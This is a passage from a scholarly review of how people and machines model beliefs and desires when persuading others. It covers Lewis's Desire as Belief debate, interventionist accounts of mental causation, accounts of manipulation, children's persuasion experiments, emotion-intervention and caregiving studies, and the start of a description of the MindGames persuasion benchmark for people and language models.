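At this point the equation holds. Anne is 0.5 confident that late opening would be good, and she would still be 0.5 confident if she learned that it was going to happen. Then a well-informed neighbour tells her that either the office will open late or it would be good if it did, or both. This excludes the bottom right-hand cell, and the other three rise to one third each. Anne is now two thirds confident that late opening would be good. But if she then learned that the office would open late, only the left-hand column would remain, and her confidence would fall to 0.5. According to Desire as Belief, she would then want late opening less, which Invariance forbids. Lewis thought the standard way of learning from evidence too well founded to give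 up, so he rejected Desire as Belief.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), reply that Invariance is false. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of something is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be. News of what someone already knows is no news at all, so it has a value of zero. For any result B, it follows that

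V(B) × P(B) + V(not B) × P(not B) = 0.

Suppose it is 8 units better for Anne if her parcel arrives than if it doesn't. The value to her of learning that it has arrived is then V(B) = 8 × (1 − P(B)), where P(B) is how likely she already thinks its arrival is. The news is worth 4 to her if she thinks the chance is 0.5, 0.8 if she thinks it is 0.9, and nothing if she is certain. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the idea goes back to Plato's *Symposium*, in which Socrates says that people desire what they do not already have.

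A friend who wants to persuade Anne to stay at home can use this without discussing whether anything is good. Anne will stay if she learns that her parcel has already been delivered, or if she thinks it will probably get there without her. Suppose the parcel has a 0.9 chance of arriving if she goes and a 0.6 chance if she doesn't, because her sister may send it. Going then adds only 0.3 to the chance. If she values the parcel's arrival at 10, going is worth 3 to her, so she will stay at home if she values avoiding the trip at 4. Her friend has stopped her by changing a belief, even though she still thinks that the post office is open and that the parcel ought to arrive.

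Rejecting Invariance does not rescue Lewis's equation, because Bradley and Stefánsson have a separate argument against every version on which things are either good or not good, without degrees. They defend a view closer to a proposal in Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. Broome thinks Hume's followers and opponents should both accept this proposal. If Anne thinks a visit to her sister has a 0.3 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.7 chance of being worth 2, she should want it to degree 4.4. On this proposal, a persuader can still change a rational person's desire by changing that person's beliefs about what is good.

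Other replies concern what "A is good" means. Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes this proposition stays the same while the person's beliefs change. If what is good for Anne depends partly on her state of mind, the proposition can change as she learns, and the equation can still hold. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it made the equation too easy to satisfy, because there is nearly always some proposition that a person believes to the required degree.

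*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) argues that Lewis assumes what he needs to prove. Campbell says that if Desire as Belief is true, Anne's confidence that late opening would be good is already her confidence that something good will happen given that the office opens late. Learning that it will open late therefore cannot change that confidence, and the table above misrepresents her beliefs. Campbell concedes that earlier work by Lewis may show that no proposition could behave like this, but notes that this work is disputed. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) argues that switching to a decision theory based on causes is not enough to escape Lewis's argument, because versions of it reappear there.

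This debate is about ideally rational people. Bradley and Stefánsson remark that everyday weakness of will would be enough to refute Desire as Belief as a claim about ordinary people. Someone can be convinced that giving up smoking would be best and still want a cigarette after dinner. A persuader who has changed someone's belief about what is good may therefore have to change the desire by other means.

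### Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Even if beliefs and desires are distinct, a persuader may be unable to change one without changing the other. To show that Anne's belief affects what she does, a remark has to be surgical, meaning that changing that belief is the only way it affects whether she goes.

A remark can be surgical even if Anne ends up with a new desire as well as a new belief. When someone learns from a remark that a fruit tastes bad and stops wanting it, the remark directly changes only the belief, and the change in belief causes the change in desire.

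"There is an ice cream truck at the park" is different, because the words "ice cream" may make listeners want some whether or not they believe the speaker. One way to tell the two cases apart is to retract the remark. Someone told that the fruit is delicious after all should want it again, but someone told that the truck has left may still want ice cream and go to a shop.

A comparison can partly separate the two effects of the ice cream remark. "There was an ice cream truck at the park last summer" also brings ice cream to mind, but gives no reason to expect any there today. If people are randomly assigned to hear one of the two sentences, and more of those who hear about today's truck go to the park, the extra visits are probably due to the belief that they can get ice cream there. This works only if both sentences make people want ice cream equally, and they may not, because ice cream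 can be more tempting when it is available.

Two effects of the same message can also offset each other, which makes both harder to detect. In Woodward's example, birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pills would make no overall difference to the risk. To find the direct effect, a researcher would have to hold pregnancy fixed by some other means and then vary the pills.

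Persuasion can fail in the same way. Suppose a teenager hears that a concert has nearly sold out. The news lowers their believed chance of getting a ticket from 0.8 to 0.5, but raises the strength of their desire for one from 5 to 8. Belief multiplied by desire is 4 both before and after, so the organisers might wrongly conclude that the announcement changed neither the belief nor the desire.

Eronen and Bringmann argue that nearly all interventions on mental states are fat-handed, meaning that they change more than the state they target. Researchers cannot adjust a thought or a feeling directly, so they have to use instructions, pictures or tasks, which are rarely precise enough to change only one thing. For example, researchers currently cannot make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. They also have difficulty finding out what else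 an intervention changed, because their only evidence is what people say about themselves and how they behave.

Their main example is research on "ego depletion", the supposed tendency to do worse at a task that takes self-control after using self-control on an earlier one. In some experiments, the earlier task was to resist eating cookies. Many psychologists concluded that self-control is a limited resource and that resisting had used it up. But resisting cookies might also make people angry or less motivated, and either could explain why they did worse afterwards. The effect is also in doubt, since a replication across many laboratories found a standardised difference of 0.04, which is close to zero.

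Despite these difficulties, researchers can still test whether a message changes what people do. They can choose at random who receives it and compare how the two groups behave, without knowing anything about beliefs or desires. The comparison cannot show whether the message worked by changing beliefs, desires or both. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, adds that such findings hold for groups and do not reveal what causes what in an individual. For example, a notice that brings more people to the post office on average could still make some people less likely to go.

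Yet Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, thinks researchers can sometimes change a belief by itself. In misinformation experiments, people watch an event, such as a pickpocket in a black hat stealing a wallet, and are later told falsely that the hat was red. Many then report a red hat. If participants are randomly assigned and the groups are large enough, Eronen thinks the false information probably produced this result by changing their belief about the hat's color.

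That is consistent with the cookie example if some beliefs have fewer connections to the rest of the mind than others. The colour of a stranger's hat makes no difference to anything most people want, whereas a loss of control affects much of what they want. In this respect, a belief about opening hours is more like the belief about the hat. The hat experiments are still limited evidence for the belief–desire model, because the behaviour they measure is little more than a statement of the belief, and they do not show a belief combining with a desire to produce a further action.

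What people do instead of the original action can suggest whether a belief or a desire changed. Eronen describes Jim, who is going to the kitchen because he wants coffee and believes there is some there. If Jim came to believe that the coffee was finished, he would probably go to the cafeteria, because he would still want coffee. If he lost the desire, he would have no reason to go to either place. Similarly, if Anne gives up on the post office and calls a courier, the remark that stopped her probably changed only her belief.

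### Surgery on a mind

When an experimenter holds a barometer's needle in place, it stops responding to the weather, and no one objects to that. A surgical change to a belief would likewise disconnect it from whatever normally determines it, including the evidence a person has seen and how they interpret it.

John Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, asks how reasons can be causes if causes are things that one can intervene on in this way. According to Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, Campbell argues that surgically changing a mental state would suspend the person's rational autonomy, so the theory needs amending before it can apply to psychology.

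If a device kept Anne believing that the post office is closed, she could stand outside watching customers come and go and still believe it. Her behavior under the device's control would be a poor guide to what she does when a friend tells her the office is closed, because then she believes it out of trust in her friend and would stop believing it if she saw the customers.

One way to answer Campbell is to drop the requirement that an intervention take complete control of the cause. Woodward describes the core idea of an intervention as a change that can affect the outcome only through the cause, and he assumes complete control in addition. A friend's remark can fit the core idea without taking complete control, because it gives Anne one more thing to consider while the rest of her evidence still influences her. Interventions of this kind are called "soft".

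Soft interventions preserve the target's autonomy, but they make causes harder to identify. The people who believe a remark may be those who trust the speaker, and that trust may also affect their behavior in other ways. Choosing at random who hears the remark ensures that the listeners are, on average, no more trusting than the people who don't hear it. But the remark may still change several things at once, which would make the intervention fat-handed as well as soft, and Eronen argues that researchers have no tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions.

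Campbell's argument therefore counts against modelling persuasion as taking control of a belief. It doesn't show that beliefs have no effects, or that a persuader cannot change them. The calculations about Anne require only that she comes to believe something different, so they are the same whether she was given evidence or had the device in her head.

Campbell has since argued that people have another way of finding out what moved someone. The review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell (Harvard University Press, 2020)* (2023) explains that he now separates general claims, such as "humiliation causes depression", from claims about one person, such as "Sally's humiliation caused her depression". Experiments can establish general claims, but to find out what caused Sally's depression, people imagine the situation from her point of view, guided by what she says and does.

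A persuader usually needs knowledge of this second kind. Anne's friend can't run a trial on her to learn which desire motivates her walk, and has to rely on knowing her. The reviewer doubts that imagination is as trustworthy as eyesight, because people tend to discover quickly that they have misperceived an object but can fail to notice a mistake about someone's motives.

### Giving reasons and operating a mechanism

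Some people will object that Anne's friend should not be trying to change her at all. In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasts two attitudes towards other people. In the participant attitude, people respond to one another as parties to a relationship, with gratitude, resentment or hurt feelings. In the objective attitude, they regard someone as a case to manage, treat or train. Strawson holds that a person who takes a wholly objective attitude towards someone can talk and even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to reason with them.

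A causal theorist can reply that giving someone a good reason is one way of causing them to act. This applies Davidson's view of reasons to conversation. When a friend shows Anne a notice that the post office is closed, she judges it genuine and stays at home. Her judgment is one of the steps by which the notice affects what she does. If the notice had been ten years old, she would have gone anyway.

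That last fact suggests a way to distinguish reasoning with someone from influencing them in other ways, though both are causal. An influence that works through Anne's judgment should weaken when the reason gets worse. If she would have stayed at home however bad the evidence was, then something else, such as a wish to please her friend, probably kept her there. Grace's pizza reduces Harold's appetite whether or not he has any reason to eat less.

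The reply answers the claim that reasons and causes exclude each other, but not Strawson's concern about attitude, because a skilled liar also relies on the target's judgment. The liar gives Anne a convincing forgery and counts on her to assess it carefully. However, planning what to say doesn't always involve a wholly objective attitude. A teacher who works out in advance which mistake a pupil is making, and chooses an example to correct it, is still reasoning with the pupil.

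Noggle's account of manipulation explains what is wrong with the forgery. On his view, beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. Beliefs should be true and fit the evidence, for example, and desires should fit what the person has most reason to do. To manipulate someone is to try to move any of these away from what the manipulator thinks would meet the standards. Telling Anne that the post office is closed is manipulative if her friend thinks it is open, but not if the friend is honestly mistaken, even though Anne acquires the same false belief and stays at home either way.

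On this account, true statements can also be manipulative. Someone who mentions the ice cream truck in the hope of tempting a friend on a strict diet gives the friend a true belief, but the attempt to arouse a desire makes it manipulative. A persuader who claims only to be supplying facts may therefore be responsible for the desires those facts arouse.

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* draws a different line between permissible and impermissible influence, arguing that the right is one to form attitudes in the light of reasons. It therefore protects people against "nonrational" ways of influencing their thinking, such as drugs. Philosophers usually describe it as a right against significant interference with a person's mind without consent. The paper's version restricts the desire route more than the belief route, since satiation and conditioning work without giving the target any reasons.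 Like Noggle's account, it concerns which methods a persuader may use, and is compatible with all of them being effective.

Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki raise a different difficulty. They argue that everyday talk about beliefs and desires shapes minds as well as describing them, an effect Zawidzki calls "mindshaping". People who say they want something give others grounds to expect certain behaviour from them, and to complain if it doesn't follow. Children learn early to have the sorts of reasons that the people around them will understand. On this view, people are good at predicting each other partly because they have made themselves predictable.

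If asking people what they want can change what they want, a persuader cannot always find out a target's desires first and then decide what to change. A man who is vaguely thinking of taking up exercise may become more committed to it when a friend asks whether he wants to get fit and he says yes. The friend meant to find out what he wanted, but the question helped create the desire. This is still a causal process, and the man may still need to believe that exercise works before he acts. But his desire had no settled strength that the friend could have measured without affecting it.

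Reasoning with someone can also change the persuader's own beliefs. In the belief–desire model as set out so far, the persuader has a fixed goal and only the target can change. But when a friend tells Anne that the post office is closed, she may answer that she rang five minutes ago and somebody picked up. Her friend might then stop trying to dissuade her from going and ask her to post a letter as well.

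## Experiments in which people choose how to change behaviour

If people understand actions as the belief–desire model describes, they should be more likely to change both a belief and a desire when they want to produce an action than when they want to prevent one. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking adults and children how to use snacks to move cartoon animals.

### A monkey, some grapes and some bananas

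In one story, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas, and there is a chair and a basket nearby. Participants try to get the monkey either to the chair or off it, and they can only add or remove a snack.

| Goal | Snacks at the start | Change to the monkey's belief | Change to the monkey's desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get it to the chair | Bananas in the basket | Put grapes on the chair | Take the bananas away |
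| Get it off the chair | Grapes on the chair | Take the grapes away | Put bananas in the basket |

The monkey will go to the chair only if grapes appear there and the bananas disappear from the basket. If the bananas are still in the basket, the monkey will prefer the basket. If the bananas disappear but the chair stays empty, the monkey would settle for grapes but has no reason to think there are any on the chair. Once the monkey is at the chair, either removing the grapes or returning the bananas should be enough to make it leave, because it will either see that the grapes have gone or want the bananas more.

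Participants chose between two advisers. Bert always said that they had to make both changes. Ernie always said that one was enough, and proposed the change in belief on some trials and the change in desire on others. Each participant saw four stories, two with each goal, about a monkey, a mouse, a rabbit and a bear. In a warm-up, participants learned that either ringing the doorbell or knocking is enough to bring someone to the door, but that baking cookies takes both turning on the oven and putting the cookies in.

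The table gives the share of choices in favour of making both changes.

| Participants | Number | Producing the action | Preventing the action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Ages 8 to 10 | 42 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Ages 5 to 7 | 42 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Adults and older children chose both changes significantly more often when they wanted the animal to act. The younger children chose both about three quarters of the time, whatever the goal.

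Choosing between Bert and Ernie means comparing the results of two plans, which may have been too hard for the younger children. So in a third experiment, Wu and colleagues showed another 42 children aged 5 to 7 one plan at a time and asked whether it would work. As the model predicts, these children more often expected a single change to stop an animal than to get one moving. But they were no more likely to expect an animal to go to the chair when both its belief and its desire were changed than when only one was. Wu and colleagues speculate that children of this age struggle to imagine both changing at once.

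Wu and colleagues registered their plans for all three experiments in advance. They left out 27% of the children they recruited, some for failing practice questions and others for technical problems or looking away from the screen. The children who remained may have been more attentive than most.

### Why many adults still chose both changes

Adults chose to make both changes in 53% of the prevention stories, although one would have been enough. Bert's plan, which makes both changes, also gets the monkey off the chair, so choosing it in these stories does no harm. Ernie's plan, which makes only one, fails in the production stories. People who understood this perfectly might not care which plan they chose when preventing an action, and if they picked at random, they would choose both changes close to 50% of the time.

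Participants may also have chosen both changes to improve the chance of success, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but the wording of the choice makes this hard to check. Bert said that both changes were necessary, so participants who only thought that making both was safer had to side with an adviser who was wrong. Charging participants a little for each change would show more clearly whether they thought the second was necessary.

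A more serious problem is that participants trusted changing the animal's desire much more than changing its belief. When Ernie proposed to prevent the action by changing only the belief, adults chose to change both instead 64% of the time, compared with 42% when he proposed changing only the desire. The figures were 82% and 45% for the older children, and 83% and 62% for the younger ones.

Most of the asymmetry between producing and preventing therefore came from trials in which Ernie proposed changing the desire. Older children chose both changes 94% of the time when producing an action. Their rate for prevention was 49 percentage points lower when Ernie proposed changing the desire, but only 12 points lower when he proposed changing the belief. For adults, the gaps were 47 and 25 points.

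This doesn't mean that people think desires are generally easier to change than beliefs. Putting bananas in the basket gives the monkey somewhere else to go, whereas taking the grapes away only removes its reason to stay on the chair, so a participant might reasonably doubt that it would get up. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation and count the difference as a limitation of their design. They used a rival snack because it is hard to change a desire directly, and they suggest that future experiments could satisfy the desire instead. A monkey that had already eaten its fill of grapes would have no reason to stay for more, but no particular reason to go to the basket either.

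The rival snack also raises the question of what counts as changing a desire. The monkey likes grapes as much as before, but they now compare less well with the best alternative, so under the graded rule the bananas could equally count as a higher cost of staying on the chair. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the monkey's overall preferences stay the same and that it learns something about the bananas. They respond that it learns nothing new about the grapes, which are its reason for being on the chair.

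### Tracking snacks instead of minds

Every change in these stories is to the scene, and the animal always knows where the snacks are. Participants could therefore have answered correctly by using the rule that an animal goes to the best snack available. Under this rule, the monkey will go to the chair only if there are grapes on it and no bananas in the basket, so bananas will draw it away from the chair. If the grapes disappear and nothing replaces them, the monkey has no reason to stay but also nowhere to go, and participants trusted this case least.

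The rule takes account of what the animal likes, but not of what it believes. An experimenter could separate the two by making the animal's belief false. Suppose the monkey sees someone put grapes in a closed box on the chair, and someone else removes them while the monkey is looking away. People who track only where the snacks are should expect the monkey to lose interest in the chair, whereas people who track its belief should expect it to go there anyway and should see that secretly removing the grapes would not stop it.

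Participants probably didn't rely on mere association, because they had to choose interventions and nobody had shown them how these animals respond when bananas disappear. But they could have used a causal rule about snacks without thinking about beliefs, since moving the snacks does change where the monkey goes. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people know some actions have two requirements than that they think of one of those requirements as a belief.

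The same doubt applies to the younger children's failure. By the age of five, most children can predict what someone with a false belief will do, and these stories contain no false beliefs. The younger children may have had trouble combining any two changes, whether or not a mind was involved. Testing the same children on a lamp that needs both a bulb and a battery would help settle this. If they did well with the lamp and badly with the monkey, the difficulty would be specific to minds.

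Wu and colleagues presented this work at the 2024 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, and no journal version or independent replication seems to have followed. Other researchers have used the distinction without testing it. For example, *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind* (2025) applies the same rule to artificial persuasive conversations, using the language model GPT-4o to infer the relevant beliefs and desires from each one. Since the rule is built into the method, the conversations cannot show whether real people follow it.

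### Children persuading parents and puppets

Psychologists had been asking children to change other people's minds long before this experiment. Moore and colleagues think these persuasion tasks are the clearest existing tests of a causal understanding of minds in an interaction, because a child has to consider how an argument will affect the listener. They also think the tasks, which often offer only a few arguments to choose from, are too simple to reveal differences among adults.

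The psychologist Karen Bartsch led much of this work. A grant summary on Grantome describes her plan to present participants, aged 4 to adulthood, with scenarios such as a child trying to persuade a parent to buy an animal. She also planned to search a large database of children's speech for real attempts at persuasion. Bartsch and Kamala London published a study using such stories in 2000. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) reports that children aged 4 to 12 in that study had to pick the argument most likely to get a mother to buy a pet or a toy.

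*Korzystanie z informacji o przekonaniach w tworzeniu argumentu perswazyjnego* (Kołodziejczyk, 2012) used the same kind of story with 165 children aged 4 to 8. In one story, a girl called Basia wants a puppy. Her father thinks it might ruin the furniture when everyone is out, and her mother thinks it will make too much noise. The child being tested suggests what Basia should tell each parent, and earns a point for addressing that parent's doubt. Promising that the puppy is quiet would earn a point with her mother but not with her father.

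In two of the six stories, children had to make up an argument for each parent. In the other four, they chose between two arguments. The wrong one either addressed the other parent's doubt or reflected what the child in the story thought. Kołodziejczyk also gave the children two false-belief tasks and asked them to explain their answers.

| Age | Average score for their own arguments (out of 4) | Average score for chosen arguments (out of 8) | Passed both false-belief tasks |
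|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 4.96 | 13% |
| 5 | 2.06 | 6.27 | 42% |
| 6 | 2.29 | 6.47 | 76% |
| 7 | 3.23 | 6.80 | over 90% |
| 8 | 2.67 | 6.39 | over 90% |

The four-year-olds did only a little better on the choices than guessing, which would average 4 out of 8. They hardly ever came up with a suitable argument by themselves, while the five-year-olds did so about half the time and the seven-year-olds about four times in five.

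Four-year-olds do better at answering objections in some tasks. *Children can understand falsification through evidence as early as age 4* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a German study in which about half of the four-year-olds, and 70% of children aged five and a half, could give a valid counterargument. At four, 90% could select the evidence that refuted a false claim about what caused something. That study also found that children can recognise a good reply before they can compose one. But its children had to show that a claim was false, whereas Basia has to work out which of several true things about a puppy will matter to the person in front of her.

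Kołodziejczyk summarises Bartsch's research as showing that children gradually start fitting their arguments to the listener's beliefs from about the age of six. In a 2011 study, Bartsch, Wade and Estes found that how well children younger than six or seven did this depended partly on whether they had to make up an argument or choose one.

In Kołodziejczyk's experiment, children who did better on the false-belief tasks addressed the parents' doubts more often. The correlation was 0.32 after allowing for age, so false-belief scores accounted for about 10% of the remaining variation in persuasion scores. The relationship was somewhat stronger for arguments that the children made up (0.31) than for those they chose (0.23). Other abilities could explain the correlation, such as language skill, which helps with both kinds of task.

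Reviewers disagree about whether Bartsch's own experiments found such a link. In a study published in 2007, Bartsch, London and Campbell asked children aged 3 to 7 to persuade characters in stories and puppet games. Kołodziejczyk writes that they found no relationship between understanding false beliefs and choosing arguments that fitted the listener's beliefs. Barajas and colleagues write that both this study and the 2000 study found a relationship. Both reviews could be right if older children did better at each task and the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, but neither review reports this. Kołodziejczyk adds that many of the children who understood false beliefs still ignored the listener's doubts when they chose an argument. Knowing that other people can be wrong does not seem to be enough to make a child think about how to correct them.

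Six-year-olds who can answer Basia's mother might still fail to choose correctly between Bert and Ernie, because Basia's mother tells them what the obstacle is. She says she doesn't want a noisy puppy, so Basia should say that this one is quiet. The children do not have to imagine two changes or work out which of them is missing. Here too, they could answer correctly without thinking about anyone's beliefs or desires, since a child who kept to the subject the mother had just raised would get full marks.

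These stories also don't test the asymmetry between producing and preventing an action. Basia always wants her parents to do something, so children are never asked to talk a parent out of, say, buying a puppy. Her parents also have only a single worry about the downsides of a puppy, and removing it is supposed to be enough to persuade them, so the stories don't cover parents who lack both a belief and a desire.

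### Persuasion in conversation

In *I Can Talk You Into It*, Slaughter, Peterson and Moore (2013) used a harder test, in which the listener argues back. They asked 63 children aged 3 to 8 to convince a puppet to eat raw broccoli or brush its teeth. As Barajas and colleagues describe the task, the puppet could refuse up to three times, each time giving a belief that justified the refusal. Children with higher false-belief scores gave a greater number of different arguments. Slaughter and colleagues counted anything beyond ordering or begging as an argument, including offering the puppet an incentive or showing it what to do, so a child could do well without changing the puppet's beliefs about broccoli.

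Children get better at almost everything as they get older, so it is hard to tell whether understanding minds is what improves their persuasion. In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman approached this problem by studying deaf and autistic children, whose theory of mind may develop late, as well as typically developing children. The 167 children, aged 3 to 12, took theory-of-mind tests and had unscripted persuasive conversations. In all of these groups, older children used more high-level arguments that were rich in information.

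Children seem to start answering a listener's stated doubts before they start appealing to what the listener wants. Kołodziejczyk reviews research from the 1970s by Clark and Delia, who studied arguments that children came up with themselves. They found that children began responding to counterarguments at around 9 to 11, and began considering how the other person might benefit only after the age of 12.

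Children can recognise such an appeal much earlier. *How Can I Persuade You?* (Samudra, 2017) asked American third- and fifth-graders (usually aged 8 to 11) to help a boy persuade his parents to let him play video games, by saying either that the games are fun or that they teach skills. The argument about skills offers parents a belief that suits a desire they probably already have. By third grade, most children had a strong intuitive sense of which argument suited the audience, but they were less able to explain why. Those who could explain it also wrote more persuasive letters. Both age groups wrote more persuasively to another child than to an adult, and the gap was no smaller among the fifth-graders. The older children were better at considering a reader in general, but no better at allowing for how an adult's outlook differs from their own.

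Barajas and colleagues tested whether understanding feelings matters more than understanding beliefs in school-age children. They asked 143 children aged 6 to 12 to imagine a friend's birthday party at which everyone gets one slice of cake. The child has already had a slice and must convince the friend's mother to give them the one left over. The experimenter played the mother and asked for up to three arguments, one at a time.

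Children who were better at working out what other people feel produced more varied and higher-scoring arguments. Scores on tasks about false beliefs and social blunders did not predict how well they did. The situation may explain this as much as the children's age does. Basia's parents say exactly what is bothering them, but the friend's mother gives no reason to withhold the cake. A child trying to persuade her therefore has no belief to correct and has to guess what might please her or make her feel sorry for the child.

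The scoring also favoured arguments about feelings. An argument earned one point if it was about the child's own needs or two if it was about somebody else, plus one point for mentioning a material consequence or two for a mental one. "You are an excellent cook" therefore scored four, the maximum. "It is the cake that I like the most" scored three, the same as pointing out that the mother would otherwise have to throw the slice away. Nobody measured whether any of these arguments would have got a child more cake, though many parents would probably find the one about waste more persuasive than the other two.

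### Choosing how someone will feel

People also try to change what others feel, for example to comfort a friend or make a rival jealous. *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* (Chen, Houlihan and colleagues, 2024) studied how people choose ways to do this, using the last round of the television game show GoldenBalls. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

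In the first experiment, 300 people saw how a round had ended and had to make one player feel more of a particular emotion. They could reverse that player's choice, reverse the opponent's or leave both alone. There were 20 emotions, including guilt, pride, relief and envy. For instance, if a player had split the money with a generous opponent, people could make the player feel guilty by having the player steal instead.

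Chen and colleagues compared these choices with those of a computer model that Houlihan and others had built to predict emotions. Given the players' choices and the size of the jackpot, the model infers which beliefs and preferences would explain what a player did. It then compares the outcome with what the player expected and wanted, including how the choice would look to an audience, and predicts how strongly the player will feel each emotion. Nobody had trained it to choose interventions. Chen and colleagues had it simulate every available change and favour those expected to produce the most of the target emotion:

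P(choose I) ∝ exp(β × E[emotion | I]).

Here I is a possible change, E[emotion | I] is the predicted strength of the emotion after that change, from 0 to 1, and β determines how strongly the model favours the best option. If β is 0, the model picks at random. As a made-up example, suppose the predicted guilt is 0.8 if the player steals, 0.2 if nothing changes and 0.1 if the opponent steals. With β = 5, the model would have the player steal about 93% of the time.

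The model's probabilities correlated closely with how often people made each choice (r = 0.86). A version based only on the money a player won, and how that compared with what they expected, did much worse (r = 0.46). A third version that left out the target emotion did worse still (r = 0.12). People therefore seem to have considered fairness and reputation as well as winnings, and to have chosen different changes for different emotions.

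In the second experiment, another 250 people designed a round from scratch, choosing what both players did and whether the jackpot was large or small. With β fixed at its earlier value, the model still predicted the choices for the players well (r = 0.78), but it predicted the choice of jackpot less well. People nearly always chose a large one, while the model often predicted no preference because its predictions for some emotions barely depend on the amount. People may assume that higher stakes intensify every feeling, or they may have thought a large jackpot would do no harm.

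These results support the idea that people choose interventions by simulating what each would do, but they provide less evidence about the role of beliefs and desires. Participants could set a player's choice to split or steal, which a real persuader cannot do, so they never had to work out what would make the player choose either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no explicit beliefs or desires might have predicted the same choices, and suggest letting people intervene on a player's beliefs or desires directly. They also asked participants only to produce emotions. Asking them to keep a player from feeling guilty would show whether people expect preventing an emotion to take fewer changes than producing one.

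### Helping now or teaching for later

Sometimes the best way to change a belief makes things worse in the short term. For example, a friend could post Anne's parcel for her. Showing Anne how to post it would take longer, but it would also help her next time, when the friend may be away.

Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, built a model of a caregiver who faces this sort of choice. The caregiver assumes that the learner plans with incomplete knowledge. The caregiver then predicts how the learner would act with different beliefs, and tries to instil the beliefs that will be most valuable later. For example, a parent might let a child lose a game so that the child learns the value of perseverance.

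The trade-off is easy to calculate when both sides are measured in minutes. Suppose that showing Anne what to do takes 10 minutes longer than posting the parcel for her, but saves her 4 minutes on each later trip. Showing her is worthwhile if she will post at least three more parcels, which would save her at least 12 minutes. If she is about to move to a country where the post works differently, her friend should post the parcel for her.

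Sundar and colleagues found that people chose as the model predicted. They preferred improving the learner's knowledge to completing the immediate task efficiently, but only when the knowledge would be useful in future. Someone who taught or helped out of habit would have made the same choice whether or not the knowledge would be useful later. This suggests that people were thinking ahead about what the learner would do with a new belief, as planning theory of mind requires.

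In *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, Kleiman-Weiner defines care more generally as acting to make someone as well off as possible later, when they will have to manage alone. In the earlier examples, Anne's friend succeeds once Anne goes to the post office or stays at home, whichever the friend wanted. A caregiver may not mind which she does, as long as she can make a good decision without help. Nobody can calculate directly what will achieve this, so Kleiman-Weiner suggests that caregivers aim to increase independence gradually, by reducing risks and letting the learner explore safely.

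In *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues), Shachnai and Leonard describe data from more than 400 American parents and their preschool children. Whether parents took over a task depended on how capable they thought the child was and what they thought the child would gain or lose by struggling with it alone. Parents were often wrong about both the child's abilities and the benefits of letting the child try, so they took over when they didn't need to. Parents with lower incomes took over more often, and the researchers are investigating whether this is because these parents have a different view of the downsides of letting a child struggle.

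## Persuasion games with human and AI persuaders

Wu and colleagues told participants which snacks the monkey liked and showed them where the snacks were, but persuaders usually have to find out what someone believes and wants before deciding what to say. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and language models can do this in a game called MindGames. In 2026, Moore and colleagues tested a newer model and also let people play the target of the persuasion.

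### How MindGames works

The target has to choose one of three proposals, for example on how to regulate AI. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes: the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. That makes nine facts, of which the target knows only five. The persuader knows all nine and has eight messages to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

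The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and scores each proposal by adding up

value of attribute × effect on attribute.

The value is 1 for an attribute the target likes, −1 for one it dislikes, and 0 otherwise. The effect is 1 for an increase, −1 for a decrease, and 0 for no effect or one the target doesn't know about. In the next table, adapted from an example by Moore and colleagues, the target likes all three attributes. Asterisks mark the facts it doesn't know.

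| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increases* | No effect |
| B | No effect | Increases* | Increases* |
| C | Decreases* | Increases | No effect |

The target starts out preferring C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. If two proposals tie for the top score, the target stays with the one it preferred first.

| Facts revealed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
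|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed, C decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal one advantage of A and one drawback of C, and withhold both advantages of B. Praising A is not enough, and neither is telling the target everything. The target's values never change, so the persuader can succeed only by changing the target's beliefs.

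Talking this target out of C would be easier than talking it into A. Of the six ways to reveal two of the four missing facts, four make the target leave C, but only one makes it choose A. This is arithmetic, not evidence about people, and persuaders in MindGames never have the task of merely stopping the target from choosing C.

Someone who revealed facts at random would rarely win. Two of the nine facts are needed, two are damaging and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

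P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both damaging facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then revealing both needed ones. Revealing more facts lowers the first chance and raises the second. Their product is highest with six facts, where the chances are about 0.22 and 0.34 and the product is 7.5%. It is 2.5% with two facts and 4.9% with ten.

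In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask what the target knows and likes, or guess. In the "shown" condition, the screen shows this information, so a single well-chosen message can win the game. In that condition, even a persuader who picked two of the four missing facts at random would find the right pair one time in six (17%).

### Bots and people as targets

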